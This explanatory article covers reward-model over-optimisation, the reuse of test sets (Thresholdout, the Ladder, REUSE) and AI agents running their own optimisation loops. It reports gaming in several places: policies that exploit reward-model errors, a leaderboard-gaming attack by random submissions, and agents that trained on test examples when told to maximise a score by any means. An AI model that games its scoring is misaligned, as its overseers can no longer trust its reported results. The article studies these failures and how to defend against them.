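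For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the proposed law explained 99.2% of the variation, but log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to √*M* explained only 80%, and growth in proportion to *M* only 57%. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, so the results show what a team could gain if it knew exactly when to stop.

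Collecting ten times more labels raises the ceiling only a little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt (*p* = 1), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 4.69 to 5.16 standard deviations, or 10%. If only 1% are relevant, the same increase raises it from 3.58 to 4.17, or 17%. A team with 1,000 comparisons and *p* = 1 would need about 8 trillion comparisons to double its ceiling.

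Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget *K* near log *M*, or more exactly near log(*pM*). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows *p* for a real task, so a team can't calculate its budget from the formula, but it can use the formula to adjust a budget that already works. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log(*pM*) by 2.3 whatever *p* is, and drawing ten times as many answers raises the KL divergence of best-of-n by about the same amount. A team whose results peaked at 50 answers per prompt could therefore try 500 after collecting ten times as many comparisons, though the experiment did not test this rule.

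### When the true objective stalls and when it collapses

The theorem limits the possible gain but doesn't explain why the true value would fall after its peak. One possible cause is the frequency of very large errors. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one, such as that of stock-market returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, no KL budget, however small, offers protection.

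A system can exploit heavy-tailed errors by almost always behaving as before and occasionally giving an answer that the reward model hugely overrates. Suppose one answer in *t*³ originally has an error above *t*. With *t* = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. If the system starts giving such answers one time in a thousand, its average score rises by at least about 1, but its KL divergence is only about 0.013. If *t* is a million and the system gives such answers one time in a million, the score rises as much and the divergence is below 0.00003. The true value hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If errors above *t* originally occurred only once in e^*t* answers, giving them one time in *t* would require a KL divergence of about 1 at any large *t*.

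Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a team that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does, the average true value of the accepted answers eventually returns to its starting level. The average keeps rising if errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit.

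With independent errors, such a team cannot end up worse than it started, because a better answer needs a smaller error in its favour to pass the threshold. The team can end up worse only if the errors favour worse answers. Errors that are neither heavy-tailed nor biased can also erase the gain if their size depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a bell curve and the reward model makes large errors only on middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers, and the average true value returns to the starting point.

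To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some of random text and some written by a language model, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. Using the best input from the search 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign that a policy could gain a large reward at a small KL divergence, though a more powerful search might still find extreme errors.

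If reward models generally have light-tailed errors, heavy tails cannot explain the fall in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold scores. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes also tend to have features people dislike, which links error to quality. In the invented support assistant's case, each answer can earn at most one pass, so error cannot hugely inflate its score, but error and quality are still linked.

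### A geometric explanation

Limits on what a system can do also produce a rise and fall, even when the proxy contains no random error. Suppose an answer has limited space to divide between help, *x*, and reassurance, *y*, where neither can be negative and *x* + *y* ≤ 1. Customers value only help, but the proxy score is *x* + 2*y*.

The steepest way to raise the score from an empty answer is to add two units of reassurance for each unit of help. Help rises along with the score until the answer is full, at *x* = 1/3 and *y* = 2/3, where the score is 1.67. After that, the score can rise only if reassurance replaces help, so optimisation continues until only reassurance is left, at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The score is then 2, and help has fallen back to 0.

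*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens in reinforcement learning more generally. The paper describes a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible behaviours form a shape with flat faces, and any reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy from inside the shape increases the true reward at first. Whenever the path reaches a new face, it has to turn, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

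One study tested the effect of optimising a proxy harder in small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent looks for an exit. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and settings. A fall was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If a team knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, it should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the support example the angle is 63 degrees, so the threshold is 89% of the steepest rate. Once space has run out, trading help for reassurance raises the score at only 32% of that rate, so the team should stop at *x* = 1/3, just before help begins to fall.

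### Comparing the remedies

Early stopping prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. This is much more than the 9% lost by stopping at half the peak's KL divergence in the earlier illustration, because the rule has to be applied without knowing where the peak is. It stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ might begin to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. The guarantee also fails if the team has underestimated θ. The rule therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

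A team can try to improve the score itself by combining several reward models into an *ensemble*, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining five models: taking the mean, the lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are *pessimistic*, because they lower an answer's score when the models disagree.

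| Invented rewards | Five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Answer B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean prefers answer A because one model overrates it, while both pessimistic rules prefer B.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model in place of people and tested up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They found that ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. The improvement was about 75% when a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which is closer to the usual disagreement between people. They saw no over-optimisation with the pessimistic rules in either case, but they did see it with the mean when labels were noisy.

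In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation, but removing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Pessimism can therefore let a team optimise further than a KL penalty alone would.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on human preference labels, starting from five base models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Similar accuracy before optimisation is therefore a poor guide to which errors a reward model will reward.

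On a summarisation task, a larger evaluator preferred answers chosen by a single reward model to unoptimised ones 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models built on the same base model, and to 90% with five built on different base models. The gain is useful, but some errors survived because every reward model made them. As reinforcement learning went on, the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long in one task. In another, where the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong.

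*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble cannot remove a bias in their average. As the ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and the trained system approaches the one that the average reward model would produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble produces the biased result more reliably. Ensembles also take more memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

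A team with only one reward model can be pessimistic by choosing among answers at random, with better odds for higher rewards, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares two ways of setting the odds. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.5. With exponential weights and a typical strength setting of 0.1, the first is 148 times as likely to be chosen as the second. With weights proportional to the reward, it is only twice as likely.

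They tested both on maths, multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. True performance tended to rise and then fall with best-of-n and exponential weights. Proportional weights prevented the fall, but performance stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough to support further gains.

Hsu and colleagues' own method adjusts the weights for each prompt, and is more cautious when many answers score close to the maximum reward. They call this a heavy tail, in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues. The method generally reached a higher peak than proportional weights, without the later fall. But they note that the estimate that controls the caution can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers per prompt.

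Fresh labels address a different cause of over-optimisation, which is that the reward model wasn't trained on answers like the ones it now scores. A team optimises for a while, has people compare the new answers, retrains the reward model and continues. If each of *k* rounds covers an equal part of the distance *d*, the reinforcement-learning curve from the 2022 experiment predicts an extra gain of β*d* × log *k* over a single round, assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round reaches its peak gain of 1.8 at *d* = 4.5, and three rounds over the same distance would reach 3.8 if these assumptions held.

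Results from actual repeated rounds are more modest. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model, instead of the latest optimised one, was the most reliable approach, but it sacrificed some flexibility.

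Fresh labels may still help more than a larger first batch. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling applies to comparisons chosen without using earlier labels, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. No remedy here corrects a mistake that the labellers also make. The experiments with gold models cannot detect such a mistake, because they define the gold model as correct.

### A team without a KL meter

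The support company's staff rewrite instructions, add tools and sometimes replace the underlying model. They have no practical way to measure how far these changes have moved the assistant, and a KL divergence would be hard to interpret anyway. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

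A team can draw that second plot by having human experts label a new random sample of answers each time the score rises by a set amount, then plotting the results against the score. Suppose the support company had labelled 200 answers whenever the judge's score rose by 4 points. If the false-pass rate had stayed at 25%, the true resolution rate would have matched the middle column.

| Judge's score (invented example) | True rate if the judge's error rates had not changed | Typical result from 200 labels |
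|---|---|---|
| 64% | 60% | 60% ± 7 |
| 68% | 66% | 60% ± 7 |
| 72% | 72% | 60% ± 7 |
| 76% | 78.5% | 60% ± 7 |

The company could not yet have used the labels to rule out a real improvement at 68%, but it could have at 72%, and would then have stopped before the last third of the false gain. The margin of error is too wide to find the exact peak of the true rate this way. The flat top of the best-of-n curve suggests that this matters little, provided the team stops when the labels stop showing improvement and does not wait for them to show a decline.

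The number of candidates can serve as a rough budget. Choosing the best of 30 versions corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.4, and choosing the best of 100 to at most 3.6, if all the versions come from the same source and nobody uses earlier scores to write later ones. People normally do use earlier scores, so they optimise harder than the count suggests. The count is still useful for comparing one month's work with another's, but the team should not take a safe limit from someone else's curve. The values of α and β are specific to particular reward models, and nobody has fitted them to people editing instructions.

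The company could easily apply pessimistic scoring by adding a second judge and accepting an answer only if both judges pass it. Suppose the second judge also passes 90% of resolved answers and 55% of unresolved ones. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the pair passes 81% of resolved answers and 30% of unresolved ones, so the gap between the two rates widens from 35 points to 51. If they make the same mistakes, the second judge makes no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest choosing judges built on different base models and expecting an improvement somewhere between these two cases. Even then, months of optimising against the pair will favour answers that both judges wrongly pass.

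## Reusing test data without wearing it out

A loop of 99 useless proposals would raise the invented support assistant's score by about 6 points on average if no proposal depended on the scores of earlier ones. In practice, people look at the scores before deciding what to try next, which can make the false gain much larger. Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*.

A test set measures a system fairly only if the choice of tasks in it did not influence how the team built the system. Suppose the support team tries a warmer greeting, sees the score rise by 2 points and keeps the greeting in its next five versions. The greeting may have happened to suit the 400 stored requests without helping on others. If so, it inflates the scores of all five versions and of anything the team later builds on them.

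A *held-out set* contains tasks that have not influenced any of the team's choices, and a *development set* contains tasks whose scores guide those choices. A held-out set becomes a development set as soon as the team acts on its score. Few teams can label a new set of tasks every time this happens, so researchers have looked for ways to get many reliable scores from one set.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

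The Bonferroni correction, the usual correction for many tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A team that wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 20 tests requires each result to be significant at the 0.25% level. This works if the team chose all 20 candidates before it saw any scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how reusing test data without precautions can fail. They simulated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes/no label, so no method could truly predict the label more than half the time. An imaginary analyst splits the examples into a training half and a test half, then looks for measurements that correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves. The analyst predicts each label by a vote of 500 of these measurements and scores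 the predictions on the test half.

The score was over 63%. To pass both checks, a correlation had to exceed one standard error in each half, and about 5% of the 10,000 measurements, or 500, do that by luck. Their correlation with the label in the test half averages about 0.015. The total of 500 such votes therefore favours the right answer by an average of 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation is above zero 63% of the time.

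The standard error of the final score is half a point, so 63% lies 26 standard errors above the true 50%. A Bonferroni correction for all 10,001 tests would require only about 4.4 standard errors, so the classifier would have passed. The correction accounts for the number of tests, but not for the analyst's use of earlier answers from the same data to build the last candidate.

### The reusable holdout

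Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the test set, which they call the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data, but has to send every question about the test set, such as a classifier's accuracy, to the program. It then works as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training answer.
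3. If they differ by more, it returns the test answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. In step 2, the analyst already knows the training answer, so they learn only that the test answer is close to it. In step 3, the noise hides the influence of any single test example. This use of noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any member. If no answer depends much on any one example, the analyst cannot tune a classifier to the particular examples in the test set.

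A question uses up the budget only if the training data misled the analyst about it. The number of questions the program can answer therefore grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout on the random data, the vote showed essentially no overfitting to the test half. In a second simulation, where 20 of the measurements carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both simulations used less noise than the proof requires. For 100 questions, a budget of 10 and answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability, the proof's formula requires about 14 million test examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those values for direct use, so the evidence that their settings work in practice comes from the simulations.

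### The Ladder

Competition organisers have a harder version of the problem, because some entrants will exploit any information they get. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, entrants predict labels that the organiser keeps secret. A public leaderboard shows each entry's score on part of the test data, and the final ranking uses the rest.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill at the task. The entrant submits random yes/no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 public labels and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6% by luck, while the majority vote would score about 61%, even though its true accuracy is still 50%. Combining *k* random submissions raises the score by an amount that grows like √*k*, compared with √log *k* for picking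 the best one, so adaptive reuse can inflate scores much more than the winner's curse alone.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, records the entrant's best score. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant can't tell whether the submission fell just short or failed badly. Most of the attacker's random submissions therefore reveal nothing useful.

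With a margin of 5 points, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The leaderboard's full history is just when those improvements happened and how large they were, so only a limited number of histories are possible. A correction for many tests becomes valid again if it covers every submission that could follow from any of these histories. Blum and Hardt use this to show that the Ladder's worst-case error grows only like the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, for *k* submissions and *n* labels, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows like √(*k*/*n*).

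Since nobody knows the best margin in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test example, and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference. They call this a heuristic, because adaptive submissions violate the assumptions of the statistical test. In a simulated attack redesigned to work better against the Ladder, this version limited the false gain to what luck alone would produce.

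When the Ladder was tested on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but not that it improves one.

Two later papers found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets entrants overfit it severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

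### REUSE: returning only the decision

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting argument to AI systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model proposes up to *K* changes to the current system. The paper's method, REUSE, compares each changed version with the current one on a fixed evaluation set and promotes at most one. The model learns only which version was promoted, if any, and receives no scores from the evaluation set. It can use a separate development set without limit.

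The comparison is a *sign test*. Say the support team compares a candidate with its current assistant on the 400 stored requests, and both versions pass or both fail on 360 of them. Of the other 40, only the candidate passes 27, and only the current version passes 13. If the candidate were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the version that passes each of these 40 requests. Its chance of passing 27 or more of them would then be at most 1.9%, which is the test's *p-value*.

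An ordinary test at the 5% level would accept this candidate, but REUSE would reject it, even as the first of the run, because it divides the 5% among all the comparisons that could take place.

This works because, before round *t*, the model has only its development data and a list of past decisions, such as "none, none, the second candidate, none". For any given list, it would propose the same changes whatever tasks were in the evaluation set. Testing those changes is therefore as valid as testing them on new data. Nobody knows beforehand which list will occur, so REUSE reserves part of the error budget for each possible list.

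If *p* of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion, and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose those rounds, then

possible histories = C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ

and each of the *K* candidates in each history gets

error share = 0.05 × [1 / *t*(*t* + 1)] × [1 / (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] / (possible histories × *K*)

The first bracket adds up to 1 over all rounds (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on), and the second adds up to 1 over all numbers of promotions, so the shares total at most 5%. With at least 95% probability, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the kind of task the evaluation set represents.

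REUSE splits each share equally between the sign test and a lower bound on the gain. The next table shows what this requires when the team tests one candidate at a time on 2,000 tasks and the two versions disagree on 200 of them.

| Test number | Promotions so far | Possible histories | Highest p-value accepted | Lead needed in 200 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 160 | 38 (1.9 points) |
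| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 96,000 | 62 (3.1 points) |
| 50 | 3 | 18,424 | 1 in 38 billion | 94 (4.7 points) |

The required lead grows because a longer run has more possible histories, and each gets a smaller share. But it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/share. The fiftieth test therefore requires about one and a half times the lead of the fifth, although its share is almost 400,000 times smaller. Testing eight candidates per round instead of one would raise the last figure from 94 to 108.

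### What the experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a standard forest dataset, where a classifier predicts from terrain and soil measurements whether a patch has a particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to the program that trained the classifier. They ran every method for 200 rounds on each of the same 30 random seeds. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 further examples that none of the methods used.

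The simplest alternative, best-of-K, promoted the candidate that scored highest on the evaluation set if it beat the current version. Two others required a statistically significant result. One tested every candidate at the 5% level, and the other applied a Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible candidates. The *optimism gap* is the gain measured on the data used for selection minus the gain measured on held-out data.

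| Method (2,000 evaluation tasks) | True gain, points | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Optimism gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

About 19% of best-of-K's promotions were false. With 10,000 evaluation tasks, its optimism gap fell to 0.15 points, but it still made 71 false promotions, while REUSE again made none.

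The Bonferroni correction also prevented every false promotion, even though it offers no guarantee when candidates depend on earlier scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that REUSE's allowance for adaptive proposals was needed. REUSE achieved three times the Bonferroni method's gain, more likely because it rarely used the evaluation set than because of its error budget. The model first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples, ten times as many as in the evaluation set, and REUSE tested the draft only when it looked clearly better on those examples. In ten further runs with the same settings, REUSE tested a draft about four times per run.

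Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. It made no false promotions, but with 2,000 tasks it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, compared with 38 for the Bonferroni method. A team that adopts the error budget without a large development set can expect similarly slow progress.

REUSE also gives useful lower bounds on the gain. By comparing the final system directly with the original, it could certify an average gain of at least 3.1 points with 2,000 reused tasks, or 5.3 points with 10,000. The true gains were about 7 points, and no bound exceeded the gain on held-out data in any of the 60 runs.

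### What the false promotions cost

The same results give a reason to doubt that all this caution is necessary. Best-of-K made 75 false promotions, but its final gains differed from REUSE's by only 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so the experiment offers no evidence that the false promotions did lasting harm.

Most false promotions probably did little harm. The worst lowered true accuracy by 0.89 points, which later improvements could make up for. The search may also have had a natural plateau, because no run by any of the seven rival methods gained more than 7.44 points. If most runs end near the same plateau, a few false promotions along the way will hardly affect the final result. Six of REUSE's 60 runs gained more, between 9.1 and 10.8 points, but six runs are too few to show that avoiding false promotions was the reason.

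A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues deliberately weakened the development stage so that more bad candidates reached the evaluation set. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current system. Without the final test, there were six false promotions in ten runs, but the final gains with and without the test did not differ significantly.

So a team that cares only about the final system, and can easily undo a bad change, may do well enough with best-of-K and a single measurement on held-out data at the end. False promotions matter more when each change adds a burden. In the support company, staff have to maintain every new instruction and customers have to live with its effects, so 13 changes are worse than three that improve the assistant just as much.

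They also matter to anyone who reads the reported gain. Best-of-K overstates the gain by 0.43 points, which adds only 6% to a true gain of 7 points but would nearly double a true gain of half a point.

### Why old benchmarks have lasted

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years without the protection of Thresholdout or Ladder. Worst-case theory suggests that these sets should have become useless. To test this, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues followed the original procedures in 2019 to build new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that accuracy was noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. If the improvements had come from years of tuning to the old sets, they should have mostly disappeared on the new ones,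 so adaptive overfitting was probably not the main cause of the drop.

Kaggle competitions provide a broader test because their final rankings use data that entrants could not tune to. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that the two scores generally move together, though some competitions have large gaps. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and entrants know that the final ranking uses other data, so these results may not apply to a team with unlimited access to its only test set.

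People can overfit a leaderboard if they try. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from the private ones.

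Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the reusable holdout and the Ladder, has since written a book on benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and the article describes his view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. The ImageNet replication helps explain how flawed benchmarks could still lead to so much progress. The old test set gave the wrong accuracy, but it could still show which of two models was better. Similarly, a reused set may remain good enough for the support team to choose between versions long after the team can no longer rely on it to tell customers that the assistant resolves 76% of requests. Even the choice becomes unreliable when the versions are nearly equal or when one of them scores well because of the judge's mistakes.

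### Short descriptions leave little room for overfitting

Several explanations for the missing overfitting could be true at once. Competing models often make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct tests. Blum and Hardt suggest that if people use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

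Bertran, Roth and Wu tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a training schedule. A short description can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular test set.

In one experiment, Claude agents searched for good models on eight tasks, ranging from census data to image generation. Another agent then summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but had no access to the test set that had guided the search. It matched the original result to within 5% for 38 of the 41 improvements. Without a summary, a fresh agent only reached the level of the first attempt, so the summaries did carry the useful information.

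Bertran and colleagues also repeated the search while telling the agent only whether each model beat the best so far, which is even less than the Ladder reveals. On all eight tasks, the final models did as well on held-out data as those from a search with full scores, or slightly better. They infer that the agents were mostly choosing between approaches so different that a yes or no was sufficient. REUSE reveals about as little, but it accepts a change only on strong evidence, whereas this search accepted any improvement, however small.

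If the explanation is right, a fresh agent working from a short summary should not be able to reproduce a gain that comes from the peculiarities of the test set. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents direct access to the test examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained their models on the test examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 results, but they reproduced all but 6 of the other 64.

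A team could use this as a quick warning test. In the support example, an instruction to check the payment record before confirming a refund is short, and a colleague could apply it to any request. Forty special rules, each written after reading one stored request, would not fit into a short summary, so the gain from them would probably disappear.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the agents had seen the test data during their original training, they could reproduce an inflated result from a short hint. The deliberate cheating was also far cruder than a normal team's gradual tuning. And a reproduced gain can still consist of false passes, because a hint as short as "sound more confident" can produce them.

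### Practical choices

The methods in this section protect against overfitting to the chance features of one test set. They don't correct a biased grader, so the support company still needs trusted labels.

The 400 stored requests are too few for careful reuse. Bertran and colleagues give a margin of error for yes/no feedback, assuming at most 50 tests and seven improvements. With 400 requests, the margin is about 8 points for the first version the team accepts and about 17 for the seventh. With 10,000 requests, the margins are 1.7 and 3.3 points. The lead that REUSE requires is also inversely proportional to the square root of the set's size. If the versions still disagree on a tenth of the requests, increasing the set from 2,000 to 10,000 lowers the lead needed at the fifth test from 3.1 points to about 1.4.

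The team can use the protected set less often by scoring all its ideas on development requests and sending only the most promising ones to the protected set. The requirements in the top half of the earlier table would then apply, rather than those at the bottom. Combining several small improvements into one candidate also helps, because the test is more likely to detect their total effect than any one of them. But a harmful change can then pass along with the good ones.

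The support company gets new requests every day, so it could collect a new protected set each month and turn the old one into development data. A new set also reflects what customers currently ask. The count of tests and promotions restarts with each set, but the company has to decide whether the 5% applies to each set or to the whole year. If it allows 5% for each monthly set, up to 46% of years could include at least one false promotion. Dividing a single 5% among the year's twelve sets avoids this, and raises the lead needed at the first test only from 38 to 48.

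Someone outside the team should keep the protected requests and run the comparisons. Bertran and colleagues enforced this separation with software that kept the test examples out of the agents' workspace, rather than relying on instructions alone. The person running the comparisons should return only "keep" or "drop", since even a remark that a version nearly passed gives the team information that the error budget does not cover. If two teams share the set and see each other's results, their tests have to count against the same budget. The same person should also log every test, including any run by mistake, because the evidence required from the next candidate depends on the number of tests before it.

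## Letting AI agents do the optimising

Some teams now let AI agents run the whole loop. An agent edits the system, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves, and then starts again, with nobody watching. Developers call this *autoresearch*, after a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

The false gain from luck alone grows only slowly with the number of candidates, so making more attempts does limited harm by itself. But agents read every score and adapt to it, so they can search for errors in the scoring as thoroughly as they search for real improvements.

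Letting an agent run the loop also removes some human judgement. A support worker who writes "your refund is on its way" can check whether anyone issued the refund, while an agent rewriting the assistant's instructions overnight may have access only to the pass rate. An agent's judgement can also get worse during a run. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff", where a loop that has accumulated successes becomes more committed to its ideas about what to try next, while those ideas become less reliable. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested automatic optimisers by letting them improve an agent on one set of tasks and then introducing a second set. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set, but they transferred weakly to the second or even made performance there worse.

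### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to get the strong model as close as possible to the performance it would have reached with correct labels. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

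The usual measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023):

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches only 64.6% with the weak model's labels, the PGR is 4.6/20 = 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

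*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported those two PGR values for the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

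The agents worked separately but shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the strong model's internals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and their best result was a little under three times the human result.

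The comparison with people is uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. A bigger problem is that the agents, though they never had the correct labels for the test questions, could submit predictions to a remote program as often as they liked and get the PGR back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a development set, so the 0.97 is not a held-out result.

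### What transferred, and what did not

Better evidence comes from tasks the agents had not optimised for. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to checking maths answers and computer code. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, which was much less for code than for maths.

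The best method clearly worked on these two small models, since luck on the chat questions could not have produced a score of 0.94 on maths. But the researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and different preference data. It gained 0.5 percentage points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

In its summary, Anthropic calls the method tried in production the agents' most effective. According to the technical report, that method had scored 0.78, so several higher-scoring methods, including the one that reached 0.97, were never tried in production.

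The method that failed treats the weak model's labels as unreliable evidence. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to choose between the two answers, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong on each example and combines the weak model's label with the strong model's choice into a corrected label. It trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the process. This can work only if the strong model's preferences before training contain useful information. On the production data, they were too weak to correct many labels.

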